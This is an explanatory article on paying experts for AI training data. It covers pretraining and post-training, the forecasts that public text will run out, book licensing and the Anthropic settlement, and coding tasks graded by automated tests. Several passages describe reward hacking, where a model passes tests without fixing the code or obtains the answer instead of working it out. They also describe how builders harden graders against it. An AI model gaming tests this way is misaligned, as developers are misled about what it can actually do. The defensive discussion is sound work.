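# Paying experts for AI training data as public web text runs short

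## How language models are trained and where paid experts come in

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers train it by running text through the program, comparing its predictions with what came next, and adjusting billions of internal numbers to reduce the error. For the first large models, nearly all of that text came from the public web, which developers could copy at almost no cost per page. They still copy it, but they now also pay programmers, physicians, mathematicians, screenwriters and other skilled people to write tasks, answers, judgments and marking schemes. This material is usually called expert data. It makes up a tiny share of a model's training data, and developers add nearly all of it late in training.

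### Pretraining

Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Each developer chooses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so token counts from different developers are only roughly comparable. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model for Korean as well as English, reports that the training text comes to 12.5 trillion tokens with a tokenizer that can combine several words into one token, and more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it compares.

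In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. This scale is affordable because nobody has to label the text; the right answer is whatever token comes next. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, pretrained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens. Most web text comes from people who wrote it for their own reasons, with no language model in mind. The supply is finite, and forecasters have tried to estimate the year when developers will have used it up.

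A pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a pretrained model prompted with "What is the capital of France?" The model may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because it is extending a pattern. All the later training that teaches it to answer, reason and carry out tasks is called post-training.

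### Post-training

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but only its predictions of the answer count toward training, not those of the request.

The next type of training data is preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same request and a record of which one a judge preferred. Developers typically use the pairs to train a second program, the reward model, to score any answer. In the standard version, if answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). This is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when A leads by one point. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so they rank answers without establishing that any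 of them is good.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well. The grader can be the reward model. Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on a stricter grader, a program that checks whether the final number is right or the code runs. This stage requires problems and a way to grade the answers, which the model writes itself.

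Lambert's figures for two training recipes show how the quantities have changed. The first recipe is for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, and the second is for Tülu 3, a 2024 open model that Lambert helped to make.

| Stage | InstructGPT | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 10,000 examples, mainly by people | about 1 million examples, mainly by other models |
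| Preference data | 33,000 requests with competing answers | about 1 million pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 requests, scored by a reward model | about 10,000 requests, scored by checking the result |

The last row understates what happened afterwards. Post-training used about 5 per cent of the computing for DeepSeek's R1, which popularised reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and Lambert reports that the share has kept growing across the industry. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then combined them by distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of stronger ones. Each field needs its own supply of tasks.

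Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for two open model families. Olmo 3 used 45 billion tokens for post-training, less than 1 per cent of the 5.93 trillion used to pretrain its 7-billion-parameter version. SmolLM3 used 37.5 billion, about a third of 1 per cent of the 11.2 trillion used in its earlier stages. A good part of post-training text is synthetic, meaning that models generated it.

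Paid writing cannot replace web text because people write too slowly. At 500 finished words an hour, writing one trillion tokens would take 1.5 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for about 750,000 people. DeepSeek-V4's larger model was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Buying expert data therefore makes sense only if it is worth far more per token than web text.

### One bug, four kinds of contribution

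Suppose an online shop's checkout page crashes whenever a customer enters a discount code with an empty basket, and someone asks a model to fix the bug. A professional programmer can help train the model to handle this request in four ways.

The programmer can write an example answer for supervised fine-tuning, containing the corrected code and perhaps a short explanation. Physicians do similar work. In Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*, the emergency doctor Alice Chiao describes entering cases that had puzzled her in practice, looking for the point where the model fails, and then writing the ideal response. This is the most direct form of teaching, and also the one in which machines have replaced people the most. Lambert thinks stronger models now write better example answers than most human writers can provide at scale, except on some of the hardest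 reasoning problems.

Alternatively, the model can write two fixes and the programmer can choose between them. Judging is quicker than writing, and most people are better at it. But the choice shows only which fix the programmer prefers, and both may work, or neither. The developer also has to keep buying comparisons, because they are most useful when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so judgments of last year's model become less useful. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one by a leading model costs less than a cent. Academic studies find that the model comparisons work about as well. The leading developers still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage, but they publish neither the data nor the experiments, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are right.

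In the third contribution, the programmer supplies a task, meaning an instruction and a grader, with no answer for the model to copy. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and data startups for the research group Epoch AI, describe the standard form. The programmer freezes a code repository at a point where some of its automatic tests fail. The environment (the files, software and tools around the task) lets the model read and change the code, and the grader then runs the tests. The model can attempt the same task dozens of times, and scoring each attempt takes no more of the expert's time. But the tests check only what their writer thought to check, so a model may find a way to pass them without repairing anything. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to this problem, called reward hacking, as the most important mark of quality.

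Tests also miss things that any experienced programmer would notice. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others. To assess these differences, the programmer can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A rubric for the checkout bug might award five points for removing the cause of the crash instead of hiding the error message, award two for a clear explanation, and deduct one for changes to unrelated files. A person or, more often, another model then marks each attempt against the list. Rubrics matter most where no test is possible. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some of its ten criteria are hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period), and others are matters of degree, such as whether the language stimulates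 curiosity. Models can draft rubrics too. Lambert prints instructions for a model to write 7 to 20 criteria for a science question from a reference answer, so a human expert may write all of a rubric, part of it or none.

### From labelling crowds to professionals

Companies paid people to prepare training data well before language models became products. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes the marketplaces that organised the work, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where anyone could post a small job at a fixed price, and Remotasks, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI. One job might be to label 100 photographs. Much of this work went to countries with low wages. In *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, Perrigo (2025) recalls his earlier reporting on contractors in Kenya, some paid as little as $1.50 an hour, who removed harmful posts from Meta's platforms. Meta later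 used those posts to try to automate the job. OpenAI hired workers from the contractors' outsourcing company to make ChatGPT less toxic.

AI developers began turning to professionals in 2023 and 2024. In Reuters' *If your AI seems smarter, it's thanks to smarter human trainers* (September 2024), Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a year earlier the company "could get away with hiring undergraduates". By the time of the article, it was using licensed physicians, financial analysts and accountants. The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering* reports that Scale AI and its competitors Toloka and Turing turned to specialists who could write complex tasks in their own fields. This change followed when developers began to train models to reason at length, and writing such tasks became a larger part of the job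 than rating a model's replies.

People disagree about how far the older work has declined. Mechanize Work, a startup that builds environments for reinforcement learning, argued in a July 2025 essay that cheap mass labelling was over because models no longer need people to teach them what a cat looks like. Perrigo accepts that the largest sums are now spent elsewhere. But Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told him that their number was, if anything, growing, and that the same people who once labelled images now check the output of finished models. Mechanize Work has a commercial interest in its argument, since it sells the product its essay recommends, and Miceli bases her claim on observation rather than a count. Both can be right, because Mechanize Work is describing spending and Miceli is describing the workforce.

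### Why developers pay

The most common explanation for paying experts is that the web lacks the material. Christine Cruzvergara of Handshake, a hiring platform that recruits experts for AI developers, says in CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* that models have "consumed much of the available data" and now need more fine-tuning and reinforcement. Handshake profits from that need, and her remark conflates a shortage of text with a shortage of particular kinds of text. The arithmetic above rules out paid writing as a remedy for the first. Expert data can fill the second gap, and would be worth buying even if web text were unlimited, because web pages mostly record finished work, such as a published diagnosis or the final version of a program's code. They seldom record how a doctor handles a patient who does not match the textbook, and almost never in a form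 that a program can grade.

Developers also want clear rights. They copied most web text without asking its owners, some of whom have sued. Commissioned work comes with a contract that settles who may use it. But Lambert warns that the standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data, and Barber and Denain found that suppliers sell some tasks to a single customer and others to several competing developers at once. A developer could also get clear rights by licensing an existing archive, so the main reason to commission work is to get material that does not exist yet.

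### Data for training and data for evaluation

Experts also write problems to measure a model rather than train it. A fixed set of these is called a benchmark. The checkout bug could be used unchanged for either purpose. In training, developers use the score on each attempt to adjust the model, while in evaluation they only record it. Barber and Denain list a third use, in which developers save the successful attempts and use them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Most of the demand is for training. An employee of one environment startup estimated that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber those for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

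A model is meant to learn from a training task, but an evaluation problem loses its value if the model has learned from it, because a high score may then reflect memory. This is called contamination, and it often happens by accident, when someone posts a benchmark online and a later web crawl adds it to the training text. The Tülu 3 paper reports a search of popular open training sets for runs of eight words or word fragments that also appeared in test questions. The search found that NuminaMath, a set of mathematics training problems, overlapped with the benchmark MATH, and that UltraFeedback, a set of preference data, overlapped with TruthfulQA.

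Sometimes the overlap is deliberate. MATH comes with an official training set, and training a model on it can raise the model's score on the test questions without making it much better at mathematics in general. Lambert goes further and says that, because good data is so scarce, training on an evaluation set that a company does not use to track its own progress is potentially a practical decision. Developers keep some tests apart for their own use but do not disclose which, so an outsider who sees a score on a public benchmark cannot know whether the model was trained for that test.

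## The forecast that public text would run out

The best-known forecast of when developers will have used up public text comes from Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared the data stock, meaning all the usable public text that people have written, with the size of the largest training datasets, and forecast the year in which the datasets would grow as large as the stock. In a heavily revised 2024 version, that year is about four years later.

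### Counting the stock

Nobody has a list of every web page, so the authors used Google's search index as a stand-in for the searchable web. They estimated that it holds about 250 billion pages, though it could be as few as 100 billion or as many as 1,200 billion. To find out how much text a page holds, they turned to Common Crawl, a free archive of scraped pages from which most open training sets are built. Its average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying the central values gives

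250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

The published median is 510 trillion tokens, because the researchers ran the calculation many times with values drawn from the whole range of each input. Their 95 per cent interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, and most of that spread comes from the page count. As a check, they also started from people instead of pages, and estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024 alone. The total for all years is about 3,100 trillion, but this includes private messages and closed social media, so they treat it as an upper limit.

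Much of this text makes poor training material. The forecasters judged a dataset's quality by how good a model a given amount of it produces, and they looked at experiments in which researchers filtered web text more and more strictly. In one experiment, the best model came from keeping only the best tenth of the original text, and adding the rest helped no more than repeating that tenth. The forecasters concluded that developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, without much harm to the model.

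The last adjustment is for repetition. A model can keep learning from the same text over several passes, though it learns less each time. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could make a dataset worth between 3 and 15 times its size. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues capped the gain at 5 times, since getting more would take an impractical number of passes. *Will we run out of data?* (2024), the summary of their revision, puts the adjusted stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A rough version of the calculation keeps a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and counts each one three times, which gives 306 trillion.

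The 300 trillion figure is therefore larger than the amount of distinct text. Without the allowance for repetition, the estimate is 10 to 40 per cent of 510 trillion, or about 50 trillion to 200 trillion tokens.

The 2022 version had estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that developers would use them up by 2024. It had assumed that high-quality text was an even mix of web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could beat the curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. The allowance for repetition raised it by another factor of two to five. Together, these changes bring the estimate to between 100 trillion and 250 trillion tokens and account for most of the revision. The estimate grew because researchers had learned to use more of the existing text, and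 it could grow again in the same way. Meanwhile, Meta had trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, 50% more than the first version's estimate of all high-quality text.

### How fast developers use it

Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, training datasets grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock of public text to be equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens by the time training datasets matched it in size. That is 40 times as much, and at the same growth rate datasets would reach it in a little over four years, in 2028.

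Past growth may not continue, so they made a second projection from computing power. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations for each token and each parameter (one of the internal numbers that training adjusts). With N parameters and D tokens, the total computing is C = 6ND. Hoffmann and colleagues had found in 2022 that a fixed amount of computing produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter, or D = 20N. Putting N = D/20 into the first equation gives C = 6D²/20, and so

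D = √(20C/6).

The amount of text needed for training grows with the square root of computing, so a hundred times the computing needs ten times the text. A training run of 5×10^26 operations needs about 41 trillion tokens, and one of 5×10^28 needs about 408 trillion, roughly the whole stock. The forecast was that developers would reach 5×10^28 in 2028. The two projections agree closely until about 2030, when limits on chips, electricity and money slow the one based on computing. Giving the projections equal weight produces a median of 2028 for the year the text runs out, with an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032.

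All this assumes that developers want the best model for a given training budget, but often they do not. A developer pays for training once but pays for computing every time the model answers someone, and each answer costs more if the model has more parameters. A company with many users can therefore save money by training a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends, which researchers call overtraining. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 210 tokens per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter version, ten times the recommended 20, and nearly 1,900 for the 8-billion-parameter version, more than ninety times the recommended 20.

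Overtraining brings the date forward because a developer can run through the stock with much less computing. The same equations give these figures:

| Overtraining | Tokens per parameter | Computing that uses 408 trillion tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5×10^28 | 20 trillion |
| 5 times | 100 | 1×10^28 | 4.1 trillion |
| 100 times | 2,000 | 5×10^26 | 204 billion |

Villalobos and colleagues thought fivefold overtraining was reasonable for leading models. At that level, they expected developers to use up the stock by 2027. With hundredfold overtraining, they expected it to run out by 2025. They included the hundredfold case because a simple model of developers' costs and revenues suggested that it might be the most profitable choice.

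### The forecast against late 2026

The hundredfold case has not happened, at least among developers who publish their figures. DeepSeek-V4's larger model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, and Motif 3 on about 12.5 trillion. If the largest datasets had kept growing 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would have reached about 58 trillion in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, puts leading models at "tens of trillions" of tokens. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the developers most likely to be ahead of the trend, do not disclose the size of their datasets.

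Prominent researchers nevertheless say that the text has already run out. The usual phrase for this comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, whom *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) quotes as saying, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more." That claim is hard to reconcile with a stock of 300 trillion tokens and published datasets a tenth of that size.

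Part of the answer may be that Epoch AI counted text that developers cannot easily collect. Common Crawl holds only about 130 trillion of the 510 trillion tokens on the searchable web. If 10 to 40 per cent of Common Crawl is good enough to use, it contains 13 trillion to 52 trillion distinct usable tokens, a range that includes DeepSeek's 33 trillion near its middle. The comparison is loose, since DeepSeek's total can include code, books, repeated passages and text written by models. A developer that relies mainly on Common Crawl could truthfully say that it has used nearly all the usable text in its collection, even though that collection leaves out most of the web's text.

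It is therefore doubtful that all text has been used, but there is much better support for the weaker claim that new useful text appears more slowly than developers' computing power grows. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the searchable web grows by between 0 and 10 per cent a year, while datasets were more than doubling. AI also writes a growing share of the new pages. According to Graphite research cited by Stanford HAI, it has produced more than half of newly published online content since January 2025.

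When demand grows that much faster than supply, even a large error in the estimated stock changes the date little. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock ten times larger lasts only about two and a half years longer. Private text would not help for long for the same reason. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms together hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), that messaging apps hold about as many, and that adding both to the searchable web would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. They doubted that developers would use this text, because users never agreed to it, the writing is probably worse, and the text is split among rival companies.

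They also ruled out paying people to write pretraining text, estimating that a useful amount would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Running short of text would slow progress but not stop it. Developers could train larger models on the same dataset. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could bring gains equal to those from up to a hundred times more computing power, after which improvement would level off. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies the case where the number of distinct tokens is fixed and computing power is unlimited. Developers can then use the extra computing power for a larger model, more passes over the text, or changes to training that reduce memorisation.

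### Repeating the best text

Muennighoff and colleagues did the standard experiments on repetition in 2023. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as showing that training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as training on new text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) adds that worthwhile gains continued to about 16 passes and ended at 40. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so repeating the web as a whole does not postpone the forecast date.

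In practice, developers repeat some kinds of text more than others. They have plenty of ordinary web text but much less of the material they value most, such as mathematics and code. As the dataset grows, this material makes up a smaller share of it unless they repeat it. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), Li, Gu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and ByteDance tested how much repetition is best for code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical writing.

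Each training run used one of the four. The researchers set aside enough of it to fill 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the run's token budget, showed it to the model between one and seven times, and filled the rest of the budget with web text that the model saw only once. For example, mathematics amounting to 5% of the budget, shown five times, would make up 25% of the training text. Every model of a given size had the same budget, so more repetition meant less web text. The researchers then measured how well the model predicted new text of the same kind.

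Mathematics did best at about five repetitions, and the other three kinds of text at fewer. Beyond that point, the model learned more about the quirks of the particular passages than about the subject. The amount of distinct text hardly affected the best number of repetitions (the correlation was 0.018). Predictability mattered most, and the more accurately a model could predict a kind of text, the more times that text could usefully be repeated. The correlation between the best number of repetitions and the model's lowest prediction error was −0.944, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the runs fall into only four groups, one for each kind of text.

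Li and colleagues found that the best number of repetitions rose slightly with model size when larger models were given proportionally more text, as developers do. Earlier studies had found that repetition harmed larger models more, but those studies gave every model the same amount of text. A developer can therefore find a safe number of repetitions on a small model and use it for a large one. But even for mathematics, the best number was only about five. If the total dataset grows tenfold, five repetitions cannot keep the share of mathematics the same, and the developer has to find or make more.

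### Rewriting existing documents

A model can also rewrite documents so that the next model trains on the same facts in different words. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used this method to recover some of the value in pages that quality filters discard. They started with 72 billion tokens of web text, and a standard filter kept 7.2 billion. They then trained a small model to rewrite pages clearly while largely preserving their meaning, structure and length, and added 7.2 billion tokens of its best output to the filtered text.

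Models trained on the mixture scored between 3.7 and 14.5 per cent higher, in relative terms, than models trained on the filtered text alone, across 22 tests and three model sizes. The improvement came from the rewriting rather than the extra quantity of text. When the researchers instead doubled the text by adding original pages that had failed the filter, the score of a model with 400 million parameters barely changed, and the score of one with 1.4 billion fell.

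Their second method, SynPro, is designed for a developer that has used all its text but still has computing power left. Yu and Xiong trained models of 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the text recommended by the formula of 20 tokens per parameter, or 0.8 billion tokens for the smallest model. Another model rephrased the documents in this text and turned them into other formats, such as a question and answer about the origin of the Delphi method, a way of collecting expert opinion.

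The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the rewriting model to produce text that was well written, faithful to the source and useful to the model being trained on it. Whenever that model stopped improving, they updated the rewriter to concentrate on what the model had not yet learned, and generated another batch. The process usually took three rounds.

They measured the results in effective tokens, the amount of new text that would produce an equally good model in a single pass. The smallest model stopped improving after about 14 passes over its 0.8 billion tokens, which made them worth 6.6 billion effective tokens. With SynPro, the same 0.8 billion were worth 34.1 billion, or 5.2 times as much. The ratio was 3.7 for the middle model and 3.4 for the largest. It rose to 8.6 in another test, which gave the smallest model 15 per cent of the recommended text instead of 10.

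Overall, the two larger models even did slightly better than models trained on the same quantity of new web text, averaging 55.8 per cent correct against 55.6, and 58.6 against 57.8. SynPro's models were well ahead on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice quiz, but behind at every size on HellaSwag, in which a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. Since SynPro turns many documents into questions and answers, some of its lead may come from practice with the format of the tests.

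The rewriting model had already learned from far more text than the experiment allowed, and some of that knowledge could leak into its output. Yu and Xiong took this risk seriously and trained the model with reinforcement learning, which raised the share of its reformatted documents that were faithful to the source from 35 to 96 per cent. Without that training, SynPro closed 39 per cent of the gap between repeating text and using new text, instead of 79 per cent. The small scale of the experiments is a bigger reason for caution. The largest started from 4 billion tokens, about one eight-thousandth of what DeepSeek used, and when models had only a tenth of the recommended amount of text, SynPro's advantage shrank as the models grew.

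Synthetic data with no source document behind it has done worse. Stern and colleagues tested a proposal to train models on artificial patterns, such as long strings of correctly nested brackets, before training them on language. In one experiment with 100 million tokens of real text and a fixed amount of computing, repeating the real text gave better predictions than using any of the computing on patterns. The patterns helped a little when extra computing was added for them, but the benefit was gone by the time the model had a billion tokens of real text.

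Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully replace missing human text in pretraining. It reports that mixing real and synthetic text can speed up training five to ten times at scale, but that the resulting models are no better than those trained on real text. With SynPro, small models did turn out better than those trained on real text, but no published result shows whether large ones would.

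### Buying text that already exists

Developers can also pay for writing that its owners do not give away. The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon for training in May 2025, and Stanford HAI reports that Meta was in similar talks with news organisations by mid-2025.

Books are the largest store of professionally edited writing outside the open web, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has obtained them at two very different prices. It first downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain books by other means. According to a court ruling that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Turvey's team bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

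Anthropic called this operation Project Panama internally. It spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books within about a year, according to court filings reported by the Washington Post in an article excerpted in beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up’s plan to scan and dispose of millions*. That is very roughly ten dollars a book.

Authors sued Anthropic, and Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025. According to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), the ruling allows developers to train on copyrighted books they have acquired legally, but Alsup did not excuse the pirated copies, since Anthropic could have bought them. The company agreed to settle that August. Dozens of AI copyright cases are still open, and other courts may take a different view of training.

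Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic must pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 books, or about $3,000 each, four times the usual legal minimum of $750. It must also destroy the pirated files, subject to any legal duty to preserve them. The authors and publishers give up their claims over past copying, but keep any claims about Claude's output and about anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025.

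Rights holders claimed 91 per cent of the books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the payment at $3,127 for each claimed book after legal fees and other costs. The author and publisher split this equally by default if the publishing contract is still in force. Several parties have appealed, mostly over lawyers' fees. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, of about 70 per cent of each award, were expected in the week of 23 November 2026.

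The $3,000 is compensation for piracy and gives Anthropic no licence for the future, though people sometimes treat it as the market price of a book for AI training. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer in the same position today could buy a second-hand copy, scan it and owe the author nothing more. A book of 100,000 words comes to about 133,000 tokens, so 33 trillion tokens of pretraining data would cost about $740 billion at $3,000 a book and about $2.5 billion at $10 a book, though the developer would need to find some 250 million books of that length.

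## Programming: tasks marked by automatic tests

Books and web pages are used mainly for pretraining, while reinforcement learning needs tasks with graders. Programming was one of the easiest professions to get such tasks from, because a computer can run a program and check what it does. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, says that coding suits reinforcement learning because tests can score attempts automatically and in large numbers. One researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed said that coding, and to some extent mathematics, "kickstarted" the effort to build training environments.

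Programmers had also published a great deal of material that AI developers could turn into tasks. Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, many of them on GitHub. To propose a change, a programmer submits a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. A good pull request for a bug contains both the fix and new tests that confirm it works. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that extracted 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 pull requests. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub.

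Kourabi and Patel report that coding environments are in higher demand than any other kind, even though many programming tasks are available for free. They believe that buyers are acquiring defunct startups just to get another private repository. Buyers pay programmers to write new tasks largely because tests taken from pull requests are a poor way to grade solutions. The best evidence for this comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from pull requests to 12 open-source Python projects.

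### The parts of a task

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints an example from SymPy, a software library for algebra. A user reported that kernS, a function that reads a formula typed as text, crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1).

The task starts from the repository as it stood just before the repair. Programmers call a saved state like this a commit, and every attempt starts from the same one so that the code is identical. The instruction is the user's bug report, including a few lines of code that reproduce the crash.

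The grader runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass after the repair. One here checks that kernS turns the text into the formula 2x/(x−1). Pass-to-pass tests pass before the repair and must still pass afterwards, which catches repairs that fix kernS but break something else in SymPy. The model sees the bug report and the code but never the tests. It reads files, runs commands and edits the code until it stops. In SWE-bench, the bug counts as fixed only if every test in both groups passes.

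All this happens inside a container, a sealed package holding the project and the software it needs, so that many copies of the model can work on the same task without affecting one another. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set of precautions for a benchmark that freelance engineers wrote for the staffing company Toptal. The container has no internet connection, and the model cannot access the project's later history or open the directory that holds the tests and the author's own solution.

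Developers also test the task before they give it to a model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running the grader on the original code, which must fail, and then on a known correct solution, which must pass. A task can pass this check and still be useless for training, for instance because the instruction omits a requirement that the tests check.

### How scores change the model

A score does not tell the model what it did wrong. The usual way to learn from scores is to let the model attempt the same task many times and compare the attempts with one another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced this group-relative method, used 64 attempts per question. If attempt i has the score r_i, its advantage is

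A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage produces a larger change. In the basic version, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. A successful repair may include an hour of pointless searching, and training reinforces the search as much as the line that fixed the bug. It takes many attempts and tasks for training to favor the useful steps, which appear more often in attempts that succeed.

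Suppose that a model succeeds once in 64 attempts, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the standard deviation is √(1/64 × 63/64), or about 0.124. The successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.016) ÷ 0.124 ≈ 7.94, while each failure has (0 − 0.016) ÷ 0.124 ≈ −0.13. The single success therefore counts 63 times as much as any one failure. The same calculation for other results gives these figures:

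| Successes in 64 attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +7.94 | −0.13 |
| 32 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 63 | +0.13 | −7.94 |
| 64 | 0 | – |

When all attempts at a task fail or all succeed, every score equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

A model can learn from a very hard task if the developer runs enough attempts. If the model succeeds 2 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 15 per cent with eight attempts, 73 per cent with 64 (1 − 0.98^64) and 92 per cent with 128. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) gives the general formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, a group of G attempts is useless with probability q^G + (1 − q)^G, the chance that all of them succeed or all of them fail. For eight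 attempts, that chance is 43 per cent when q is 10 per cent and 66 per cent when q is 5 per cent.

Useless groups take a lot of computing in programming. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes the post-training of an open model, notes that each score requires starting a container and running a test suite, after an attempt in which the model may have used its tools hundreds of times. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, offers one remedy. Its developers discarded questions that the model always or never answered correctly and drew new ones until the batch was full. They also found that the number of questions with a perfect score kept rising during training. A task therefore stops being useful after a while, and developers need harder ones as the model improves.

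Partial credit is another remedy. Mehta and colleagues, who work for the data supplier Surge AI, scored each attempt by the fraction of the requested checks it passed, so passing 3 of 12 scored 0.25. Even when no attempt finished the job, the better ones usually scored higher than the worse ones. But partial credit could reward a model for adding new features even if it broke old ones, so any attempt that failed even one pass-to-pass test scored zero.

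### What the buyers and builders look for

Barber and Denain's interviewees put resistance to reward hacking first. A model can hack a programming task by exploiting gaps in the tests or by getting hold of the answer instead of working it out. Even one successful hack matters a lot under the group-relative formula. If 63 honest attempts at a hard task fail and one dishonest attempt passes, the dishonest one gets the advantage of 7.94, and training strongly reinforces whatever the model did.

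The founder of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations". Models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but preventing it remained a top priority. Builders can look for weaknesses in a grader by deliberately writing bad solutions. For 30 of the 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE, Vrdoljak and colleagues included cheating solutions that the grader had to reject. For 35 tasks, they included valid solutions that differed from the author's and that the grader had to accept.

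The interviewees also wanted tasks of the right difficulty. Several put the minimum success rate at 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, which fits the arithmetic above. A task that the model never solves may be impossible, so one founder would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer.

A training run needs tasks at several levels of difficulty. One researcher asked for a "smooth gradient" from easy tasks to hard ones, and another interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0, 5 and 30 per cent. As the model improves on the easier tasks, it starts to solve some that it had never solved. Once it succeeds on a task about 70 per cent of the time, the developer might drop that task. The formula still produces a learning signal, but the model has less left to gain, and the attempts use computing power that could go to a harder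 task.

Finally, a researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should be similar enough to draw on common skills. Tracing an error through unfamiliar code, for example, is useful in almost any repository, unlike a trick that works in only one project.

Finding people who can write such tasks is apparently easier than managing them. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling up the "number one bottleneck", and a researcher worried about how to tell whether contractors were using a language model to do the work. Another founder thought that task writers needed knowledge of the field and skill in prompting models more than a background in machine learning.

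### Screening SWE-bench

OpenAI's work on SWE-bench shows how hard it is to judge a task's quality by reading it. In 2024 it hired 93 developers experienced in Python to screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the instruction left out essential information and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question.

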